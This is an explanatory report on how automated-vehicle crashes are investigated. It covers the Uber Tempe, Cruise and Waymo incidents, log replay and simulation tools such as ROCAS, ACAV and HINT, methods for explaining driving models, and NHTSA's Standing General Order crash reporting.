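The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time to impact. This underestimates the time available, because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. The case that the operator could have prevented the crash is therefore stronger, since the NTSB's distances imply that she could have started braking up to 2.7 seconds after the car reached the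 straight section of road, or 4.3 seconds after the radar first detected the pedestrian.

An earlier handover on the same trip shows how little the car's alert could have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had come a second earlier, when the system detected the emergency, she would have had to react much faster than she did the first time.

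Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of this operator. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

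Until autumn 2017, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat to record events. Uber removed that employee after introducing the tablet, which it said made the work simple enough for one person and allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB pointed out that the second employee could also have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. When testing resumed, Uber brought back the second employee and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away.

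The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the board's own conclusion, from its review of the research, that people are very poor at watching automation for rare failures. A company that relies on a human monitor as its main safeguard can expect that monitor to fail, and the board's one recommendation to Uber was about managing safety across the company.

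### Cruise's robotaxi and the woman underneath it

The next major case involved a car with no one on board to supervise it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

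Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi's software had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other driver hit her. The more serious failure came after the impact, when the software had to determine the type of collision.

The car's software classified the collision as a side impact. Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response* quotes Exponent's finding that this led the car to pull over towards the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent identified three underlying errors: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

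Exponent also found an error in the semantic map, which labels the parts of a road, such as lanes and kerbs. That error probably explains the mistake about position, because a car has no need to move to the outermost lane if its software registers that it is already there.

Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, because it gets the car out of moving traffic. The UN rules for Level 3 cars also favour stopping where the risk is lowest. In San Francisco, that kind of manoeuvre caused further injury because the software had not registered a person under the car. Investigators of a driverless taxi crash therefore need a record that continues well after the first impact and includes how the software classified the collision and what it checked before moving. A private car's crash data may stop too early to capture this.

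Exponent blamed specific components, but outsiders have limited means of judging whether the evidence would support another explanation. Cruise commissioned the analysis and said the findings agreed with the company's own. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet-law research centre, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants and notes that the published version is heavily redacted.

### What Cruise showed regulators

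On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One reason, according to Cruise, was that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward after the impact and dragged the woman. The car's logs could not resolve this dispute about what people had been told.

After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The full video of the incident lasted 45 seconds and included the dragging. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the whole video, but that only part got through because of internet problems. Quinn Emanuel called it "a fundamentally flawed approach" to assume that a video relieved the company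 of its duty to explain the facts. The firm also found that executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024).

A poor connection could explain why officials did not see the dragging, but not why nobody told them about it. To settle such a question, investigators need the car's data, the meeting notes, the messages between staff and the version of the video that each person saw. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

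A judge at the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to attach Quinn Emanuel's report to a settlement motion, and Cruise (2024) then notified the commission that the report was public. The software engineer Dan Luu read five news stories about the report before skimming it himself, and concluded that the writers of four of them had probably not read it.

### A child in Santa Monica

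In January 2026 the NTSB opened investigations into two incidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The NTSB's preliminary accounts, both published on 3 March, establish the sequence of events but not the causes.

On 23 January a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the taxi and from a school security camera. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling at 17 mph past a line of five vehicles waiting on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and ran across the street in front of the taxi. The taxi braked, hit her with its front right and stopped almost immediately.

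Federal regulators initially described the girl as running out from behind a double-parked SUV, and NHTSA (2026), which opened its own inquiry into the crash, noted several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB instead reported that she passed between two vehicles queuing at a stop sign. This difference could affect what the software should have anticipated, because children often get out of cars queuing outside a school.

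NTSB gives neither the time at which the software detected the girl nor the speed at impact. The published figures come from Waymo. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also cited its own model, in which an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both cars braked at 8 m/s², the Waymo car would only have to start braking about a quarter of a second earlier to produce that difference, so the comparison depends heavily on the reaction time the model assumes for the human driver.

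Waymo's statement also leaves out the car's earlier speed. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. If the taxi had come through the slower zone, it would have left it about two seconds before the impact, and might have been speeding then. The car's log should easily show whether it was, since the check needs only a position and a speed. NHTSA said it would examine how well Waymo's cars keep to speed limits near schools.

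After the crash, a Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to the kerb. Unlike the Cruise taxi, the Waymo taxi stayed in place until a person told it to move. The agent's view of the street and instructions to the car are therefore evidence about how safely the taxi behaved after the impact.

### A one-word answer in Austin

The other investigation did not involve a crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an unoccupied Waymo taxi approached a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for it. The taxi's software then sent a remote assistance agent, also in Novi, the question "is this a school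 bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

Five human drivers also passed the bus: three before the software sent its question to the agent, a fourth before the agent replied, and a fifth behind the taxi.

Unlike the Uber system, the taxi's software had stopped in the right place and sent the right sort of question to a remote agent, but the agent, more than a thousand miles away, gave the wrong answer. Under the SAE definition that NTSB cites, remote assistance is information or advice, so the agent was not driving. In practice, though, the advice worked as permission, because the taxi stayed still until the reply came and then set off.

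Investigators still have to find out why the agent said no. The agent was asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have answered either part. The lights were strobing, and a still image taken between flashes might have shown them unlit. The picture could also have been delayed or too small, or the agent could have made a mistake. NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what the agent saw or how long the reply took. Investigators need the images as they appeared on the agent's screen, with the time of each message, to distinguish between these explanations.

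Investigators also need to know how the software weighed the agent's reply. Waymo could have designed it to ask again, consult a second person or stay put if its cameras still showed the stop arms extended. Investigators might learn from the log whether the software had its own estimate of the bus's signals and whether the agent's answer overrode it. If it did, the underlying weakness would be, as in Tempe, a safety measure that depended on one person being right.

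Remote assistance has since attracted wider scrutiny. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote operators.

### Whether Waymo's software fix worked

The January incident was part of a longer series. NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a media report of a Waymo taxi passing a bus in Atlanta in September 2025. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by late November and 23 by 23 January, while Atlanta's schools counted nine from May 2025. Cameras mounted on the buses filmed the Austin cases, providing evidence that did not come from Waymo, but they did not record the software's decisions. In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it would look for similar incidents.

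Waymo said it had finished updating its software by 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles the following month. The defect could cause a taxi to pass a school bus after slowing or stopping, and the taxi in Austin did this eight weeks after the update. If the taxi passed the bus because of the agent's answer, an update that only made the software better at recognising buses would not have prevented it.

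On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, says that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a blog about AI failures, says that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March.

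The timing shows that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it, because the period after the update may have been longer and the taxis may have met many more buses. Waymo argues that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, have caused no collisions in these incidents and perform better than human drivers, whose violations in Austin it said had fallen from more than 10,000 a year. But human drivers also make far more trips there, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter for both groups. Waymo's logs should contain the data for its own cars.

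Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's school buses were picking up and dropping off children. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November 2025, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. The district said the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when its software is proven to be breaking traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. An investigation of the decision to keep operating needs the company's internal risk assessments, which vehicle logs would not contain.

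Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* says that NTSB is also looking into a 25 March incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, and reports of Waymo cars driving past lowered railway crossing arms. CBS News reported that the board's school bus inquiry could take 12 to 14 months, which would put its findings in early 2027. NHTSA's query could make progress sooner if it separates cases where the software failed to recognise the bus's signals from cases where a remote agent told the car to go, because Waymo would need a different remedy for each.

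## Replaying and simulating the crash

The NTSB built its timeline of the Tempe crash from a playback that Uber supplied. A playback displays what the software computed at the time. In log replay, engineers run the driving software again on the recorded sensor data. If the results match the original ones, they can change one thing, such as a setting or another vehicle's position, and find out whether the car still crashes.

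### Running the recording again

A replay takes five steps:

1. Recover the raw data from every sensor, with the time at which each reading arrived.
2. Obtain the exact software that was in the car, including its neural networks and settings.
3. Load the map that the car was using and its calibration data, which describe where each sensor sits and which way it points. If a camera's angle is wrong by one degree, an object 60 metres away appears about a metre to one side, possibly in the wrong lane.
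4. Run the software, starting several seconds before the events of interest so that it can rebuild its tracking history.
5. Compare the new object lists, planned paths and brake commands with the ones that the car recorded.

The last step is possible only if the car stored its software's outputs as well as its sensor data. Uber's test car stored both, but the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia did not store enough of either, and investigators cannot re-run a perception system on six thumbnail images.

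Even with a complete log, two runs can give different results, partly because of timing. The parts of a driving system work in parallel, so the planner may have used an object list that was a tenth of a second old in the car, but get a fresh one on a faster laboratory computer. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, and distorted the information passing from perception to control in about half of them. Delays, missed objects, phantom objects and blind areas all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A replay with shorter delays than the car experienced can therefore remove the fault that investigators are looking for.

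Dropped frames cause a similar problem. An overloaded computer may skip camera images that the recorder still saves, so the replay gives the software images it never processed on the road. Calculations can also vary between runs because graphics processors split long sums between thousands of small units and may add the parts in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The differences are tiny, but they can move a confidence value from just below a braking threshold in one run to just above it in the next.

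Investigators therefore need to run the unaltered recording several times before they change anything. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each of their test cases at least three times because outcomes varied. The spread between runs shows how much variation to allow for. Within that range, the replay must match what the car recorded, with the same objects appearing and vanishing at the same moments. The event data recorder is a separate module, so investigators can also check that its speed trace fits the replayed brake commands. If the software brakes for the van in the replay but did not on the road, the replay is missing something, perhaps a delay or the right software version, and can't yet explain the crash.

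Recorded images also don't react to what the software does. If a new version of the software brakes for the van two seconds earlier, the log will still show the van approaching at 62 mph. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe the feedback between software and sensors as a central difficulty, because the software runs hundreds or thousands of times in one short scene and each output affects what the sensors pick up next. To learn whether earlier braking would have prevented the crash, engineers need a simulator that redraws the scene as the car slows, and the answer depends on how realistic the simulator is.

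Shaw and colleagues found only 15 papers on debugging these systems. One technique they describe saves the software's complete internal state at the moment of failure, so that an engineer can reload it and step through the decisive calculation line by line. The developer has to build this capability into the software before the crash.

### A red truck in a roundabout

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for a cause. In one case, LAV, an open-source research system, is driving a simulated car round a roundabout when the car brakes to a halt for no apparent reason, which could cause a rear-end collision on a real road. ROCAS reproduces the stop, then changes the surroundings while leaving the software alone. When it removes a red truck ahead, the car drives on, so the truck triggered the stop.

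Next, ROCAS puts the truck back and changes the settings instead. Raising the car's maximum speed makes no difference, but raising its brake threshold does. One of LAV's neural networks uses a telephoto camera to estimate the probability that the car should brake for a red light or a hazard, and the car brakes hard whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1. From this angle, the truck looked enough like a red light to push the estimate to around 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the car continued. (The paper also lists 0.2 as a sufficient value, which leaves hardly any margin.)

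ROCAS looks for the smallest change that prevents the crash. The car must still arrive at the scene as it did before, because otherwise the search could prevent any crash by keeping the car parked.

Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, is much harder to search because it has 1,114 settings. ROCAS narrows the search by comparing the crash run with a run in which a change to the surroundings prevented the crash. It scores each pair of messages between modules from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different) and looks for the module whose messages first diverge by more than the usual noise. This reduced the number of settings to search by 85.8% on average. Without this narrowing, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

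Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, and for ten types it found a setting responsible for the accident. It failed when other vehicles hit a stationary car from the side or behind, and when a car with no possible route went off the road. In both cases the car's software lacked a function that no setting could supply. Three types accounted for 116 of the 144 accidents, so the test was less varied than the number of types suggests.

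Changing a setting can prevent a crash even if that setting wasn't the cause. In one group of Apollo cases, the diagnosis is convincing. The software treated anything moving at less than 0.99 metres per second as stationary, so it did not predict that a car moving at 0.98 would enter its path. Lowering the limit to 0.5 prevented the collision. But in some of the LAV cases, the car stopped for a traffic light meant for a different direction, and ROCAS's remedy was to raise the brake threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. This keeps the car from stopping for the wrong light, but might also keep it from stopping when it should. The actual mistake was in the neural network, which ROCAS did not alter.

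Feng and colleagues checked for harmful side effects using 200 slight variations of the original scenes, and the altered settings did better than the old ones. This doesn't test whether the car still stops at ordinary red lights. They acknowledge that a person must still work out why a setting mattered.

### Working from the messages alone

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) looks for causes without running the software again. The tool, also for Apollo, removes the parts of a recording unrelated to the crash, then checks the remaining messages for wrong predictions, unsafe plans and loss of control.

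ACAV reduced 17 seconds of one recording to four. The Apollo car overtook one vehicle at a junction because it had wrongly predicted the path of another. By the time it corrected the prediction and decided to give way, it was travelling at 39 km/h with less than 14 metres left to stop. Stopping in that distance would have required braking immediately at more than 4 m/s², and the car was skidding.

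ACAV found causes in 103 of 110 simulated crashes and missed seven minor scrapes. But all the crashes happened in rain or snow, and "vehicle out of control" was among the causes in all 103, so the label doesn't distinguish them. Sun and colleagues also planted eight known faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. ACAV was right in 96.44% of the crashes with prediction faults and 85.73% of those with planning faults. It treated an error as the main cause if that error lasted much longer than the others. That rule suits persistent faults like the planted ones, but it may overlook a fatal error that is brief.

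*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a tool that uses "what if" runs in a simulator to find the single message that led to a violation. The paper reports perfect accuracy on a set of real bugs.

HINT, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, traces failures to the code. It uses language models to identify the module at fault, then compares what the design documents require with what the program does. In one real Apollo bug, the car did not overtake a barely moving vehicle because a faulty filter in the prediction module, which has more than 29,000 lines of code, discarded the correct forecast. HINT identified faulty modules more accurately than ACAV, partly because ACAV was built for collisions and the test included other failures.

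HINT ranked the faulty section of code among its top five candidates for seven of nine real bugs, and ranked it first for only two. This very small sample is consistent with a true top-five success rate anywhere from about 45% to 94%. HINT also needs the source code and design documents, which an outside investigator has to get from the manufacturer.

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes when preventing the crash takes more than one change, and better software won't fix this. *AUDITA* (2026) gives the example of a robot with two planning programs that both produce the same unsafe plan. The accident is prevented only if both are corrected, so a one-at-a-time search identifies neither as a cause. Similarly, in Philadelphia, neither earlier detection nor removing Ford's 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles would by itself have made the cruise control slow the car in time.

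AUDITA also repeats each altered run many times and reports the probability of an accident, with a margin of error. This is less misleading than relying on a single run in which the crash happens not to occur.

### Recovering the software from a wreck

To replay a crash, investigators need the network that was in the car. If a network keeps learning after it leaves the factory, the manufacturer's copy may no longer match. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik et al., 2024) addresses this problem with a tool that extracts a neural network from a copy of a computer's memory. The tool finds the objects that machine-learning programs leave in main memory and follows their links through lower-level data to the network's internal values on the graphics processor. It then rebuilds the network on the investigator's computer, where the investigator can test it with any input. In trials, the tool recovered all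 30 networks, including some for recognising road signs.

Recovering the network from a crashed car would be harder, because ordinary computer memory loses its contents soon after the power fails. Someone would have to copy the memory while the computer was still running, and the copy would contain the network but not necessarily the images it had processed before the crash. If a carmaker changes its networks only through software updates, investigators could much more easily use the version number to find an archived copy.

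Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that the data would already exist when something went wrong. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the machine's internal state. Winfield's group later concentrated on social robots, which assist people or keep them company. It published a draft open standard for their recorders in 2022, covering sensors, movements and control decisions, and tested an investigation on a staged accident. A small indoor robot produces far less data than a car with several cameras and lidar, so these trials don't show how much data a car's recorder could practically store.

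### Putting an attentive human in the car

Replay may establish why the software braked late, but not whether a person would have done better. Analysts use counterfactual simulation to examine that second question. They reconstruct everyone's position and speed, replace the automated driver with a mathematical model of an attentive human, and compare the impact speeds. The model needs assumptions about when the human could recognise the danger, how long they would take to react and how hard they would brake.

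Small changes in these assumptions can make a big difference to the result. The table varies them for the late-braking car, which was travelling at 62 mph and hit the van at about 46 mph. In each row, the human brakes fully on a dry road.

| Distance at which the human recognises the van | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.5 s | Stops 13 m short |
| 100 m | 2.0 s | Hits at 6 mph |
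| 100 m | 2.5 s | Hits at 35 mph |
| 80 m | 1.5 s | Hits at 24 mph |

The human does better than the software in every case, but the benefit ranges from a slightly less severe crash to no crash. At night, both the recognition distance and the reaction time are hard to establish.

Some driver models use fixed values. Guidance in UN Regulation 157 assumes a careful driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk and decelerates at no more than 0.774 g. Waymo's more elaborate model, NIEON, is named for its driver, who is non-impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. This driver starts to respond when another road user behaves unexpectedly, so a sudden swerve produces a faster response than a gradual drift. Waymo's researchers based the timing on recordings of real drivers in crashes and near misses.

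In 2022 Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested NIEON on a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which the simulated driver had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The estimated reductions in serious injury risk were 84% and 93%, respectively. NIEON is a demanding standard because no real driver pays attention all the time. But Waymo's staff reconstructed the crashes, designed the human model and ran the comparison.

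The same conflict of interest affects the company's claim that an attentive human would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at about 14 mph and that its taxi had slowed to under 6 mph. A model like NIEON represents how a driver responds once a conflict has begun. It does not establish how fast a careful person would have been driving beforehand, past a queue of cars outside a school, and that speed matters at least as much as reaction time.

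If Waymo's modelled human driver approached at the taxi's 17 mph, took one second to react and braked at 8 m/s², the impact speed would have been 14 mph. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site, the same driver would have hit the girl at about 8 mph. At 12 mph, the driver would have stopped in time. This calculation ignores the girl's movement. A slower car would have arrived when she was further across the road, which could have made the outcome better or worse.

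Waymo's figure may well be right for the question Waymo used its model to answer. To check it, outsiders need the taxi's path, the moment the girl became visible, and the reaction time and approach speed Waymo assumed. The NTSB could rerun the simulation with its own values.

### When an end-to-end system explains itself

In an end-to-end system, ROCAS can identify the object that triggered a crash but not the faulty module or setting. Engineers have therefore looked for other ways to explain what these systems do, such as heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the model. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) notes that researchers mostly use such maps as illustrations after the fact.

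A heat map that glows over the van does not prove that the model detected the van and took it into account. Many of these maps display attention, which is how much the model draws on each part of its input at some intermediate stage, and later stages may not use that information. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing attention with a more direct test, which removes objects from a simulated scene one at a time and measures how the car's driving changes.

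Removing objects gives better evidence because it tests the effect of changing the input, but it can miss redundant causes, just as a one-at-a-time search does. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead adds objects one at a time to an empty road. In its example, a car needs to turn left across a junction, and either of two objects would make it stop. If only one is removed, the car still waits for the other, so neither appears to matter. Adding each object separately shows that both do. However, this method can miss objects that matter only in combination, such as two parked cars that block the way only together.

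Other systems produce explanations in words. *CorrectAD* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text. The model receives six camera views of a collision and the path that an end-to-end planner chose. CorrectAD prompts it to "simulate the decision-making process" and judge whether the foreground, the background or the weather was the cause, with a confidence score. This model didn't drive the car and has no access to the planner's internal activity. Its guess may be useful for improving the planner, which is CorrectAD's purpose, but an investigator could not rely on it. If the real cause was a delayed frame, the model could not detect that, and it could still attribute the collision to rain with a confidence of 0.8.

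A driving model that explains its own decisions is somewhat more promising, but its explanations can still differ from how it drives. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests for this by requiring both an answer and a driving path. In one example, a car is going straight at 5.86 metres per second and a truck is parked on the other side of the road. The question is whether the car could have kept going without adjusting its steering if the truck had drifted half a lane towards the centre. The model must answer yes or no and give its path for the next 1.5 seconds. If it answers no but its path runs straight ahead, the explanation doesn't match the driving. If the answer and path agree, the test has ruled out only this kind of error.

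Investigators also need a model to reason backwards from an accident to what would have had to be different to prevent it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that the models' reasoning is more commonly limited to how the car's action might change, with the currently observed scene held fixed.

These explanations are best used as suggestions for what to test. If a model's explanation is that glare hid the van, engineers can edit the glare out of the recorded images, replay them several times and see whether the car brakes. If it still doesn't brake, the explanation is wrong, even if it sounds plausible.

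### Rebuilding a crash from reports

Most crashes leave no sensor log to replay. Several recent projects reconstruct them from police reports, recorder data or video, increasingly using language models.

*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) turns American crash reports into simulations on copies of the real roads. A language model works backwards from the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events to estimate where each vehicle started. Of 100 reports, 35 were unsuitable, often because the road had a bridge or tunnel, and another 13 did not produce a collision. The remaining 52 count as successful if the simulated crash is within five metres of the real one, the vehicles turn or go straight as reported, and the points of impact are within two hours on a clock face. This is close enough for TRACE's purpose, which is to test how other driving software copes with a similar crash, but too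 loose to decide whether a particular car had time to stop, since a car at 62 mph covers five metres in almost 0.2 seconds.

*Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined reports and scene diagrams with event data recorder files from 277 rear-end crashes. Its language models had to work out which vehicle hit which, and which recorded event belonged to the first impact. The models got every case right, including 39 confusing ones on which analysts without specialist training scored 92.31%. Two researchers had labelled the correct answers by hand, so perfect accuracy means agreement with their labels. The result is useful for sorting large numbers of files, but the task was much narrower than explaining a crash.

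Video can fill in some of what written reports leave out. For *SAVeD*, Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) collected 2,119 social media clips of cars with driver assistance, including 1,040 collisions, 602 near misses and 477 cases in which a driver stepped in after the system made a mistake. They estimated time to collision from the images and used clues such as captions and the position of the driver's hands to judge whether assistance was on. A clip can show that a car failed to react to a lorry, but not whether the system missed the lorry or detected it and did not brake.

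These methods rebuild only the vehicles' movements, so they cannot show what the software processed. The late-braking car would follow the same path in a reconstruction whether or not its software had detected the van. If the manufacturer provides the software, engineers can run it in the rebuilt scene. But it will then be responding to a simulated van, with simulated headlights and reflections, and may detect the van even if it failed to do so on the road.

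## How crash data reach regulators, courts and the public

Engineers need the manufacturer's data and software to replay a crash, and people outside the company can't ask for them until they know the crash happened. In the United States, they mostly find out from reports that a federal order requires companies to file about certain crashes. NHTSA uses the reports to look for possible defects. Researchers, journalists and lawyers also use them, sometimes for purposes to which the reports are poorly suited.

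### The Standing General Order

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Bosch, Mobileye and Nvidia. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

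A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software switched off just before impact, as Uber's did 0.02 seconds before the collision in Tempe. NHTSA also treats the system as engaged if a driver tries but fails to turn it on. At 62 mph a car covers about half a mile in 30 seconds, so some reports will concern crashes in which a person had been driving for that distance.

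The thresholds depend on the level of automation. "Vulnerable road user" here means anyone outside a car or lorry, including motorcyclists.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, a vulnerable road user struck, or an airbag fired | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report for this alone | Report within 5 days |
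| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage than that | No report | Monthly report, but only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The five days start when the company receives "notice", which NHTSA defines to include unverified customer complaints, news stories and lawsuits. A company that fails to report faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

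Before the 2025 changes, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital case or a collision with a vulnerable road user, and a tow-away alone made a Level 2 crash reportable. Several companies also had to report the same crash. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the new version of the order as significantly easing some duties, though there had been speculation that the government would repeal it. A fall in Level 2 totals after June 2025 could come from the new threshold alone, because a tow-away by itself no longer makes a crash reportable.

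In May 2026 the agency replied to fourteen public comments on the order and left it unchanged. Its notice, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), rejects collecting near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also defends leaving out minor bumps in which another vehicle hits the automated one, on the ground that these rarely give NHTSA anything to act on. That is probably true of most of them, but they include cases where a robotaxi brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, and a series of those may be the first outward sign of a perception fault.

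The reporting duty lasts for three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### Why the totals are not crash rates

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. NTSB found that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks afterwards, from a post on an online forum its staff monitored. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. The one-day deadline for reporting fatal crashes started when Ford found out, so the company could comply with the order even if it reported a death a month after it happened.

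Ford's telematics programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had fired, although that is one of the simplest signs of a serious crash. The crash data that the Philadelphia car sent to Ford also did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. Drivers or their representatives were the source of 16, and the source of another 11 is unknown. Only two list telematics as the source, and in one of those Ford had actually learned of the crash from the driver.

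Tesla filed 2,439 reports over the same period, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, and nine filed fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics. Based on NTSB's percentages, the other manufacturers together learned of only about a quarter of theirs that way.

Suppose two manufacturers each have 200 crashes with the same system switched on. One receives a signal whenever an airbag fires, while the other hears from one owner in ten. The public files would show 200 crashes for the first and 20 for the second, so the company that monitors its cars better would look ten times as dangerous.

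Telematics may not explain the whole gap. The 17% of Tesla's reports that came from other sources still amount to about 415, four times the next manufacturer's total. Many other companies' cars also have the technology. NTSB cites an industry study in which 54% of 2023 models from nine other manufacturers had lane centring. Tesla's drivers might use their system for more miles, complain about it more readily, or crash more often while using it. The reports are not enough to distinguish between these explanations because companies do not have to disclose how many cars they have sold or how far people drive with the automation on.

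The public can download the data from NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which warns against treating the reports as a representative sample or comparing companies' totals. One crash can appear in several reports because companies update their accounts or file separate ones.

### What researchers have drawn from the reports

Researchers need mileage to calculate a crash rate, and only a few robotaxi companies, including Waymo, publish it. Teoh and colleagues (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had a rate of police-reportable crashes 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which cites that figure, examines whether automated cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. This comparison needs no mileage and can include every company.

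Jang started with 3,773 filings and removed, among others, duplicates, crashes in car parks and cases in which the system was not engaged, which left 2,450 incidents. Only 828 of these could be compared with human driving, because the human data, a national sample of police-reported crashes, end in 2024. Companies must also report scrapes that nobody would report to the police, so Jang repeated the analysis with several definitions of a crash serious enough to compare, and accepted a difference only if it held under all of them.

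Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. A type's share can shrink simply because another type is more common. If other drivers often run into the back of robotaxis, every other type will make up a smaller share of the total, even if it happens just as often per mile.

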